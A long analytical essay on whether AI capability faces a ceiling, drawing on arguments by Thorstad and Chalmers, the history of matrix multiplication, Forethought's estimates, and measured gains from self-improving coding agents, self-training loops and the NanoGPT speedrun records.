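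These objections undercut much of Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, but they are not evidence that gains shrink. Thorstad's evidence for that comes from the history of research, which he compares to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, whoever is fishing, so he expects AI researchers to face the same decline as human ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

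Whether such figures point to a ceiling depends on how one extrapolates them. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. An eighteenfold fall in productivity during that increase corresponds to a growth exponent of about 0.8. With that exponent, a fixed number of researchers would have raised the transistor count roughly as the fifth power of time, which is slower than exponential growth but has no ceiling.

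The drug figures allow a different reading. A fortyfold fall in fifty years is a halving about every nine years. If the rate of discovery kept halving on that schedule and spending stayed constant, the total number of future drugs would be only about what researchers would find in fourteen years at today's rate. But if the decline depends on how many drugs researchers have already found, a slower rate of discovery also slows the decline, and the total may have no bound. Thorstad's figures are not enough to tell which reading is right.

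Thorstad's evidence on computing power supports the argument for a ceiling even less. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. He finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, so he concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

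Linear growth, however, eventually passes every level. If a chess program keeps gaining 50 rating points a year, its total gain has no upper limit. Thorstad's evidence is enough to support his own claim that AI will not quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It would support a ceiling only if we also assume that the exponential growth in computing power must end and that nothing else could replace it.

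One of his arguments, taken from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, does lead to a finite limit, for the same reason that Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts to end. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be shortened without limit but the last tenth cannot be shortened at all, the algorithm can never become more than ten times faster. This limit applies to the speed of that algorithm, so it disappears if someone finds another algorithm that doesn't need the part that cannot be shortened.

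### Limits of the problem

Matrix multiplication is an example of a problem that sets its own limit, and mathematicians know both the current record and a level that no record can pass. A matrix is a table of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n makes eight times as much work. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω (omega), is the lowest power of n that any method can approach when n is large. It can't be less than 2, because a computer has to write down all n² entries of the answer.

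In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A computer can apply the trick to blocks of a larger matrix, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on, which brings the exponent down to log₂ 7, or about 2.807. The table lists the main records since then.

| Year | Exponent | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.1926 (from 3) |
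| 1979 | 2.7799 | 0.0275 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 0.043 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.104 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 0.0018 |
| 2012 | 2.3729 | 0.0008 |
| 2022 | 2.37187 | 0.0010 |
| 2024 | 2.37134 | 0.0005 |

The best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell by 0.62 up to 1990 and by about 0.004 in the following 34 years. It seems to have levelled off near 2.37, but the only proven lower bound is 2, and nobody knows whether most of the remaining 0.37 can be achieved. Many mathematicians suspect that the true exponent, ω, equals 2, but nobody has found a method that comes close.

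Researchers have proved limits on how far particular methods can go. The records since 1990 all build on an identity that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published that year, and researchers improved them by analysing ever higher powers of it. In 2015, when the record stood at 2.37286, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that this exact approach could never reach 2.3725 and that a wide class of variants could never reach 2.3078. In 2019, Josh Alman showed that an even more general family of methods, applied to identities of the Coppersmith–Winograd type, could not do better than 2.168.

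These barriers are all above 2, so each one limits a particular method. In 2022, Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got past the barrier at 2.3725. They noticed that the usual analysis wasted something when it combined the parts of the identity, and by recovering some of that waste they reached 2.37187. The 2015 proof of that barrier was correct, but it did not cover their new analysis.

The exponent also has little connection to the speed of actual computers. The methods behind the recent records are faster only for matrices too large for any machine to store. AlphaTensor, an AI system that DeepMind presented in 2022, found a more practical method, which multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Applied repeatedly, it gives an exponent of about 2.777, only slightly below the 1979 record. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the gain over the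 schoolbook method can be at most a factor of 10,000.

In other problems, known solutions are already close to the best possible. Any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs about 18.5 million comparisons for a million items in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs at most 18.95 million, so later research could have cut worst-case comparisons by at most 2.5%. A program that sorts whole numbers by their digits avoids this limit because it doesn't compare the numbers with each other.

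Nobody knows which kind of problem designing AI systems most resembles. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms over several decades. On large datasets, close to half of the algorithm classes hardly improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. A class that didn't improve may be at its limit, as merge sort nearly is, or there may be improvements nobody has found yet.

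### Limits of resources

*Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable*, an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies essay by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, responds to a list of possible bottlenecks from the researcher Anders Sandberg: economic growth, investment, experiments, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that none of these is likely to matter much. Most of them would in any case limit how fast an AI system improves rather than how capable it can become.

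The inequality of Jafari and colleagues implies that a resource can guarantee a ceiling on capability only if its total supply over all future time is finite. Energy and data therefore raise different questions, because electricity can be supplied continuously while a library holds a fixed amount of data.

The energy supply for AI is far from any physical limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. They suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these increases would multiply AI's energy supply by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's light from space would add about nine more. These calculations cover what physics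 allows and leave out cost, politics and construction time.

Chips could also become more energy-efficient. Current chips perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume about ten erasures per operation, which gives a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, six orders of magnitude above current chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle pass that limit.

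If both limits held, the supply of computing power would stop growing but continue at a constant rate. Suppose that ability rises by a fixed number of points whenever the total computing power used so far grows tenfold. With a constant supply, ability then rises by the same amount from year 1 to year 10, from year 10 to year 100, and from year 100 to year 1,000. It eventually passes every level, so resource limits of this kind don't set a mathematical ceiling. They do set a practical one, because within a human lifetime the curve is hard to tell from a flat one.

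Training doesn't use up data, but a fixed library limits a system that has learned everything the library can teach it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a system trained on a small database could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad grants that larger datasets help, but replies that humanity already has that knowledge, which has helped people only to a limited extent. A system that can run experiments can produce new data, and how fast it learns then depends on how long the experiments take.

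Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of something they need, such as energy. But he thinks that foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of machines, and that these machines would probably find more. His reply weakens the claim that resources set a low ceiling, but it doesn't address the more common danger of a shortage that arrives before the new supplies do.

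### Limits of a method

A method has a ceiling if perfecting it yields only a fixed level of intelligence. Chalmers's example is brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. Better emulation makes the copy more faithful, but a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. He calls methods "extendible" if people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems, and he counts machine learning and artificial evolution among them. An emulated brain might still run faster than the original, or help its designers find an extendible method.

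A method can approach its limit while the problem still has plenty of room for improvement, as with computer chips. Thorstad writes that the narrowest parts of the best transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more transistors into the same area makes circuits overheat. New factories cost billions of dollars. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the present kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient. Reaching Landauer's limit would take an improvement of six orders of magnitude, so the remaining factor of several thousand would require a different kind of chip.

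A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. It can therefore carry out only a limited number of consecutive calculation steps per word, however well it is trained. This limits what it can do when it answers at once, but reasoning models get past the limit by writing out intermediate results first. Similarly, a coding agent that rewrites only its scaffold can improve only as far as its fixed model allows.

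The most general argument for a ceiling on present methods is the computer scientist Hector Zenil's 2026 argument that language models cannot improve indefinitely by training on their own output. In his model, a share of the data in each round of training comes from the outside world and the rest from the system itself. As the outside share goes to zero, the system loses diversity, because each finite sample misses some of the rarer things it could have produced. Its picture of the world also drifts at random, because no outside data correct it. Zenil attributes both effects to learning from finite samples, so in his view a change of architecture would not help.

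In a simple version of the first effect, a system produces N examples each round and then learns to reproduce exactly the mixture in them. Its diversity, measured as the chance that two of its outputs differ, falls each round by an average of 1/N of its value. With a thousand examples a round, diversity halves after about 700 rounds, and with a million, after about 700,000. In both cases it eventually goes to zero. But if 1% of each round's examples come from outside, the thousand-example system keeps about 95% of the outside data's diversity indefinitely.

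How the system handles its old data matters as much. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of training on synthetic data in linear regression, a case they could solve exactly. If each round's output replaces the previous data, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the new data are added to the old, the error after n rounds is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the error after the first, because the nth round makes up only 1/n of the data and its noise is weighted by the square of that share. That sum never exceeds 1.645, so the error stays bounded and the system does not collapse.

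Zenil's conclusion holds under his condition that outside information fades away. That information doesn't have to be human text. A chess program can improve by training only on games against itself, because the rules of chess determine who won. Zenil extends his argument to training in which the system that checks the model's outputs makes mistakes. He proposes combining neural networks with methods that search for the programs that generated the data, which is itself an attempt to renew outside information. His argument is strongest for fields where no reliable check exists.

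### How a new method raises the ceiling

Suppose that one method approaches a level of 1,000, and progress has become very slow at 990. A new method with a ceiling of 10,000 gives the same researchers room to improve by 9,010 points instead of 10. Progress can then jump, as it did in matrix multiplication in 1981, when Arnold Schönhage's new approach lowered the exponent by more than 0.25 after a decade in which it had fallen by less than 0.03. Burtsev's finite frontier behaves the same way when a breakthrough moves it.

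New methods don't by themselves remove the ceiling, because the ceilings of successive methods may also approach a limit. If each new method raises the ceiling by half as much as the one before, from 1,000 to 1,500, 1,750 and 1,875, no method will get past 2,000. If each raises it by 500, there is no overall limit as long as new methods keep coming. Whether total gains are bounded then has to be judged from the ceilings of successive methods, which provide far less data because a field may see only a handful of major methods in a century. For problems with a proved minimum amount of work, such as matrix multiplication, the gains are known in advance to be bounded.

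Chalmers expects renewed gains because designers can make large changes as well as small ones. A process that takes only small steps uphill can end on a minor peak, but a designer may see a better region some distance away and jump to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". Eth and Davidson describe possible workarounds in AI research. If training runs take too long, AI systems that do research could concentrate on prompts, scaffolds and brief further training. If large experiments cost too much, they could extrapolate from small ones, or even move to a kind of AI that needs little training. Eth and Davidson concede that these workarounds could slow progress.

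Thorstad grants that researchers may find ways around a physical constraint, but he expects growth to slow while they search, and perhaps afterwards. The history of matrix multiplication fits his caution better than Chalmers's optimism. After Coppersmith and Winograd, nobody improved the exponent for twenty years, and nobody has since found a gain as large as theirs. But few mathematicians were searching. The dispute is over whether many thousands of AI researchers would shorten such gaps, and the examples so far can't settle it.

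### Estimates of the room left in AI software

The premise that the ceiling is near has the fewest figures to support it. The figures for software come mostly from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, and concern training efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues call algorithmic efficiency. Eth and Davidson measure the return to research as the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. If AI does the research on fixed hardware, a return above 1 makes progress accelerate. The return must be zero at the limit of what software can do.

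A return below 1 produces what they call a fizzle, in which progress slows but need not reach a ceiling. In their example, the return stays at 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If the return never changed, software would keep improving roughly as time to the power 7/3. It would reach a ceiling only if the return fell to zero.

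Eth and Davidson don't estimate where the limit lies, but they give reasons to think it is more than slightly above the human level. People differ widely in ability, and humanity still gains from larger populations and more specialisation. The first AI systems able to do all AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. Both numerical estimates are based on this comparison with the brain.

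Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that a human's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Writing before OpenAI had released any model called GPT-6, they guessed that training it would take 10²⁹. If operations are equally useful in both, human learning is five orders of magnitude more efficient. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

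Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025) breaks the distance to the ceiling into separate guesses. It starts from a system that can do all AI research and was trained with 10²⁸ operations. Davidson and Houlden place this system 2 to 6 orders of magnitude behind human learning, then list ways learning could be better than it is in humans.

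| Source of improvement on human learning | Lowest factor | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 | 100,000 |
| Spending all study time on relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| Freedom from the physical constraints on brains | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best features of different people | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
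| Better coordination between copies | 3 | 10 |

The lowest factors multiply to about 7,000 and the highest to about 10¹⁴, which gives Davidson and Houlden a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They think the upper end is extremely high and that some of the gains may overlap, so they lower it to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude from the comparison with the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective computing power for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this total with 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

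The first row accounts for four of the ten orders of magnitude between the low and high guesses. It rests on a rule that language models should be trained on about twenty tokens (roughly, words) of text per adjustable parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in thirty years, far fewer than the rule would require. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio for a brain may be completely different. They also note that no recorded gain in training efficiency comes close to the gains they project. The largest documented one, for models at the level of GPT-2, was two orders of magnitude in three years.

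*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has little support for its numbers, as its authors acknowledge. In their summary on the Alignment Forum, they call the gains beyond human learning "a massive remaining uncertainty". In the discussion on LessWrong, one of them says the method was to interview people about possible improvements, ask how large they guessed these would be, and have others review the results. In the same reply, the author calls the allowance for further fundamental improvements "especially ungrounded" and agrees that the true range should be wider than the one in the model. Because Davidson worked on both estimates and both start from the brain, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

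The assumed distance to the limit affects the pace of progress long before software gets near the limit. Davidson and Houlden let the return to research fall by the same amount with each order of magnitude of software improvement, until it is zero at the limit. Their median starting value is 1.2. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the return drops below 1 after less than two of them, and progress slows from then on. In their simulations, at least three years' worth of progress fits into one year in about 60% of cases, and at least ten years' worth in about 20%. They advise against trusting more than one significant figure. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* notes that fitting thirty years of progress into one would take either thirty orders of magnitude of improvement or a major change of paradigm.

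The estimates are of gains in efficiency, so they have to be converted into gains in intelligence before they bear on Good's forecast. By the rough figure that Cunningham and colleagues use, multiplying efficiency by e adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Six orders of magnitude, the nearest ceiling in Forethought's range, would then add about 90 points, which is four and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Sixteen would add about 240. The relation comes from a much narrower range of efficiency, so it may not hold that far out.

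## What happens when AI systems revise their own work repeatedly

Researchers have run small experiments in which an AI system improves itself over repeated rounds, and recorded how much each round added. These systems are far from designing their own successors. Most of these experiments change only the software around a fixed model or retrain a small model on its own output, and few run for more than a handful of rounds. But the gains are measured, so the rate at which they shrink can be compared with the rate needed to keep their total bounded.

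### The scaffold argument and its assumptions

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs tests and revises its draft in a loop. Its scaffold is everything around the model, such as prompts, tools and tests. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask when such a loop must run out of gains. They give each draft a quality score between 0 and 1. If the first draft scores V₀ and round t raises the score by ηₜ (eta), then

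η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

If the maximum score is 1, a first draft that scores 0.6 leaves at most 0.4 for all later rounds together, so the gains must approach zero. If the agent's edits can only reach scores up to some lower level B, the total gain is at most B − V₀, where V₀ is the first draft's score. B is fixed as long as the set of reachable edits is, but a new scaffold may enlarge that set and raise B. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and keep it for later rounds, when it can try patches it couldn't check before.

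The argument assumes that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set while the model stays frozen, and that every frozen model has some highest level that no scaffold it can build will get past. Together, these assumptions imply that a frozen model's improvement has a ceiling, but not that the ceiling is near or that the gains will shrink steadily on the way. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want safety auditors, who mostly reassess a system after new training, to also watch for agents that rewrite their own tools.

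The paper acknowledges that it proves neither assumption. The second is doubtful if the scaffold may include a program that trains another model, since the new model could have abilities that the old one lacks. Scoring from 0 to 1 also builds a ceiling into the measure. The claim that an agent can escape a ceiling only if its gains stay above a fixed floor is too strong, because the terms of the harmonic series (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) shrink toward zero while their sum grows without limit. On a scale with no maximum, the total improvement from a growing scaffold with shrinking gains could therefore be either bounded or unbounded.

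### Four rounds on 55 programming tasks

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested a coding agent on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub. The agent had four rounds for each task and used one of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds, the agent worked under one of three conditions. It received no information about its last attempt, its previous patch alone, or that patch with a list of the tests that still failed. The researchers ran each combination of task, model and condition five times, for a total of 1,650 runs. After each round, a program ran the repository's own tests and scored the patch by the share that passed.

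| Model | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

Each of Sonnet's gains is about 43% of the one before. If that ratio held, all further rounds together would add only about 0.022. Haiku's third gain is nearly as large as its second, so its gains don't shrink by a fixed ratio. The third gain is about a third of the first, which matches a decline of 1/n. The gains must eventually fall faster than that because the score cannot exceed 1, but four rounds are too few to show when this would happen.

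The gains could also have shrunk without the agent nearing any limit. The averages include tasks the agent had already solved, which add zeros, and the agent stopped working on a task once it passed. Of Sonnet's 275 runs, the number that could still improve fell from 113 to 49, and the remaining tasks were the harder ones. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out both problems and say that running every round on every task in a fixed set would remove them.

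The choice of model mattered much more than the kind of feedback. Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of the tasks and Haiku 44% to 49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The kind of feedback had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule one out.

Adding agents helped less than one might expect. Picking the best answer from several agents reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it. A majority vote could beat the best agent if the agents failed on different tasks. But on 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of a pool of 30 agents from the same model family failed, so a vote would have failed too.

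### Development sessions with and without AI

The second set of data covers 401 sessions of ordinary work at a software company, in which developers working with AI made 1,211 commits (saved batches of changes). In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines changed fell over the session. On average, each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before. If that continued indefinitely, the total number of lines changed in a session would approach about 4.3 times the number in the first commit.

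The shrinking changes in the AI sessions look like the bounded case, and a frozen model with a fixed set of reachable edits would explain them. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same pattern, with a ratio of about 86%, in 9,395 sessions by programmers who worked before AI tools existed. Those programmers could learn and pick up new tools as they worked, and their changes still shrank. Programmers commonly make the big changes first, then polish, and stop when the task is done. Changes in the AI sessions may have shrunk for the same reason, because the model was near its limit, or both, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The slightly faster decline in the AI sessions doesn't settle the question, because the two groups worked in different years on different things. The number of lines changed is also a poor measure of improvement, since a one-line commit can fix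 the worst bug.

The theory also implies that if a stronger model can reach more edits, more of what it writes should survive to the end of the session. But the share that survived was roughly 55% both in sessions with Claude Opus and in sessions with Sonnet, a weaker model. Developers chose which model to use, though, and often gave Opus the planning and Sonnet the writing.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to find the cause but have not run it. They would test one fixed model with four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that lets it run tests, one that also lets it search code, and one that lets it write tools and keep them for later rounds. With each scaffold, they would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If their hypothesis is right, better scaffolds should raise that share, and only the last should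 let it rise during a run. If the share is about the same with all four, scaffolds of this kind don't expand the set of tasks the model can solve.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system that rewrites its own scaffold, and it gives partial evidence on the same question. The system started with a simple coding agent built on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and let it modify its own code for 80 iterations. In each iteration, the program picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent read the records of its test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The program then scored the new version on a benchmark and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.

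The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% of tasks solved to 50%, an average of about 0.4 points per iteration. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, not its improved successors, made all the modifications. That version's early gains tapered off quickly. Thus, with the same frozen model, gains were larger when improved agents made the modifications than when the original agent made them all.

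That result is consistent with the assumption that a scaffold can extend what a fixed model can reach, but it doesn't establish it. One feature the system invented was a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a second model choose the best. Such a routine may find only answers that the original agent would have found with more tries. The experiment did not measure how many tasks the original agent could solve with many attempts, so its results don't show how much of the 30 points came from wider reach and how much from better search.

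The gain also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the finished scaffold, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% in the original scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the same change raised the score only from 23% to 33%. The researchers expect the frozen model to eventually limit the system. Eighty iterations took about two weeks, and they leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving the score.

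Later systems change more of the self-improvement process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot alter its own rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

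### Bounded and open-ended loops

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), divides self-improvement loops mainly by how much of the loop the system can change. In bounded self-refinement, the system improves against a fixed, external test. In open-ended self-improvement, it also changes the test or the way it improves. By that definition the Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded, since people chose its benchmarks and selection rules. Chen and colleagues class nearly all the work they surveyed as bounded. They also find that self-improvement works best where a reliable check exists, such as a proof checker, and worst where a model judges its own work.

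The distinction between loops with a fixed test and open-ended loops doesn't exactly match the distinction between bounded and unbounded totals. A loop with a fixed test has a bounded total if the test has a highest score, but some tests, such as chess ratings, have none. An open-ended loop may stop improving after three rounds. If a system changes its own definition of better, its gains from different rounds are no longer on the same scale and can't be meaningfully added. To ask whether such a loop has a ceiling, an outsider has to choose a measure and keep it fixed.

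### Models trained on their own output

Another kind of loop changes the model itself by training it in each round on answers that it or its predecessor produced. The gains often shrink after the first round, but the size of the drop and the length of the run vary between studies.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested a setup in which no larger model or human could supply the improvement. A model with 4 billion parameters sees two examples of text before and after some transformation, such as shortening a name, and writes a small program that performs it. An exact checker runs the program on further examples. In each round, the model attempts new tasks and trains only on its own programs that pass the check.

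*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a model that learns to judge answers about images. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), a model learns to write spreadsheet formulas from plain-language descriptions by training on its own earlier formulas.

| Loop | Gain by round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easier tasks | 7.2 points, then 1.9 | 2 |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | 5.1 points, then 2.8 | 2 |
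| *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* | 10%, then about 3% a round | 4 |
| *FormulaSPIN*, formulas unlike the training data | 5.7 points over four rounds, then −0.2 and +0.3 | 6 |

Only the formula experiment ran long enough to show a plateau. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.1% and then stayed near 69%. Self-play fine-tuning teaches a model to prefer reference answers to its own, so little is left to learn once the two look alike. The plateau is therefore specific to this training method, model and set of references. The image judge did not level off in this way. After a large first gain, it kept improving by about 3% a round. If gains of that size continued indefinitely, their total would have no limit, but four rounds are too few to tell whether they would continue.

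Strozzi's experiment is also short, but it includes a check on what the gains consist of. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts works. In the run Strozzi examined most closely, two rounds of training raised the share of easier tasks solved from 46% to 53%. But with 64 attempts, the untrained model solved 68% and the trained one 61.5%. The same reversal appeared on the harder tasks and in all four independent training runs. Training had made the model quicker to produce solutions it could already find, but had narrowed the range of solutions it tried. Strozzi calls this amplification and reserves "compounding" for loops whose gains accelerate or that solve tasks the original model could not.

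In the first run, the gains on the harder tasks grew from 3.2 points to 3.9, which on its own would have looked like acceleration. Strozzi repeated the training four times with different random seeds, and the second gain was smaller than the first in all four repeats.

The experiment tested one small model on one narrow kind of task for two rounds. The checker could only reward programs that the model had already found, so the loop could not push the model towards unfamiliar ones. Strozzi describes a contrary result by Liu and colleagues, who trained models by reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. Their models solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Strozzi's tasks cannot cleanly test for this, because the categories that the untrained model seemed unable to solve turned out to have too few examples.

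The narrowing may also come partly from how researchers sample a model's output. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tracks entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy fell by 60% over four rounds of standard self-training, or about 20% a round. Training on exact samples from the model's own distribution would leave its confidence unchanged on average. The usual procedure discards the least likely words before sampling, which makes the next model more confident, and the same cut then removes even more of that model's variety. This part of the decline depends on a setting researchers can change, unlike the loss of diversity that Zenil attributes to finite samples.

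### The NanoGPT speed records

The longest public series of gains comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set the starting time of 45 minutes in May 2024. A copy of the project's record table in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* lists the first 21 records, and METR (2026) counts 77 by March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes.

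| Records | Time in minutes | Combined speed-up | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 45 to 13.1 | 3.4-fold | 28% |
| 7 to 11 | 13.1 to 7.2 | 1.8-fold | 13% |
| 12 to 16 | 7.2 to 3.8 | 1.9-fold | 14% |
| 17 to 21 | 3.8 to 2.93 | 1.3-fold | 5% |
| 22 to 77 | 3.0 to 1.43 | 2.1-fold | 1.3% |

The last row starts slightly higher because the organisers changed the timing rules. Gains from individual records varied much more than the averages. Record 12, which adopted a newly released software library, made training 43% faster, right after two records that had gained 5% and 8%.

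The contestants' gains can be compared with the series 1/n, whose total is unbounded, and 1/n², whose total is bounded. Speed-ups multiply, so the comparison uses their logarithms, which add. If the logarithms had fallen as 1/n, scaled to match the actual 15-fold speed-up from the first 20 improvements, training would have been about 42 times faster after all 76. If they had fallen as 1/n², scaled to match the same 15-fold speed-up, it would have been only 16 times faster. The contestants reached 31 times, so their gains shrank a little faster than 1/n.

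Gains that shrink as 1/n^1.13 match both totals. Their sum is finite, but the ceiling would be more than a thousand times the starting speed, or a training time of about two seconds. This is not a forecast, since a slightly smaller exponent would remove the ceiling.

The time fell less steadily than the number of records suggests. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that it stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth within three months. METR's classification of the records helps explain the large early gains. Most of the first 20 records imported or adapted techniques that others had already published, while a third of the later ones were new inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas for 3-fold and invented ones for 1.6-fold. The early contestants were partly using up a stock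 of existing ideas, which is one reason gains might shrink well before a method reaches its limit.

METR also warns that the table leaves out failed attempts, which makes it unclear whether the later records took more effort. A faster way to train a small model doesn't make the contestants better at finding the next speedup, so the series shows how gains decline on one problem with almost no feedback between gains.

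### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents have since joined the contest. METR found four records that credit an agent alongside a person. None of these was a deep idea, but many recent human records weren't either. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, May 2026) reported a larger trial on a related contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Two agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

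BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* illustrates how much an AI system's gains depend on its starting point. An automated system from the developer Recursive cut the NanoGPT record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a gain of about 3%. When the same system started from a weak program that took about 15 minutes, it cut the time to roughly 185 seconds within days, almost five times faster. Many of the ideas it needed for the larger gain were public by then, and METR notes that models may have learned such ideas in training.

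Karpathy ran a similar experiment on another of his projects, which he called autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent ran 700 experiments on a small model over two days without supervision. It kept 20 of the changes, about 3%. Those changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

The nanochat leaderboard tracks the hours needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The time fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91 and then 2.76 within a week in early 2026. According to RepoPilot, the next entry came from a change of training data and the two after that from autoresearch. Apidog reports a time of 2.02 hours before the two autoresearch rounds and 1.65 after them. The new data therefore cut the time by about 27%, and the two autoresearch rounds together cut it by 18%. If Fortune's 11% refers to the first round, the second cut about 8%. Two rounds are too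 few to show whether the gains were approaching a limit. The agent's underlying model also stayed the same throughout, so its discoveries did not make it a better researcher.

### Speed-ups across generations of models

Gains from one model to the next have been much larger. Anthropic reports that its models could make training code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026, a roughly 17-fold increase in the speedup within a year.

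These figures come from different models, not from successive rounds of one closed loop. Anthropic's staff trained each new model using more research, data and computing power, so the rise reflects those inputs as well as whatever earlier models contributed. Isolating the feedback would require knowing how much of the faster code went into training the next model, and how much that improved it. People also still direct the work. Chen and colleagues note that Claude reportedly wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, while deciding which problems to pursue remained the bottleneck.

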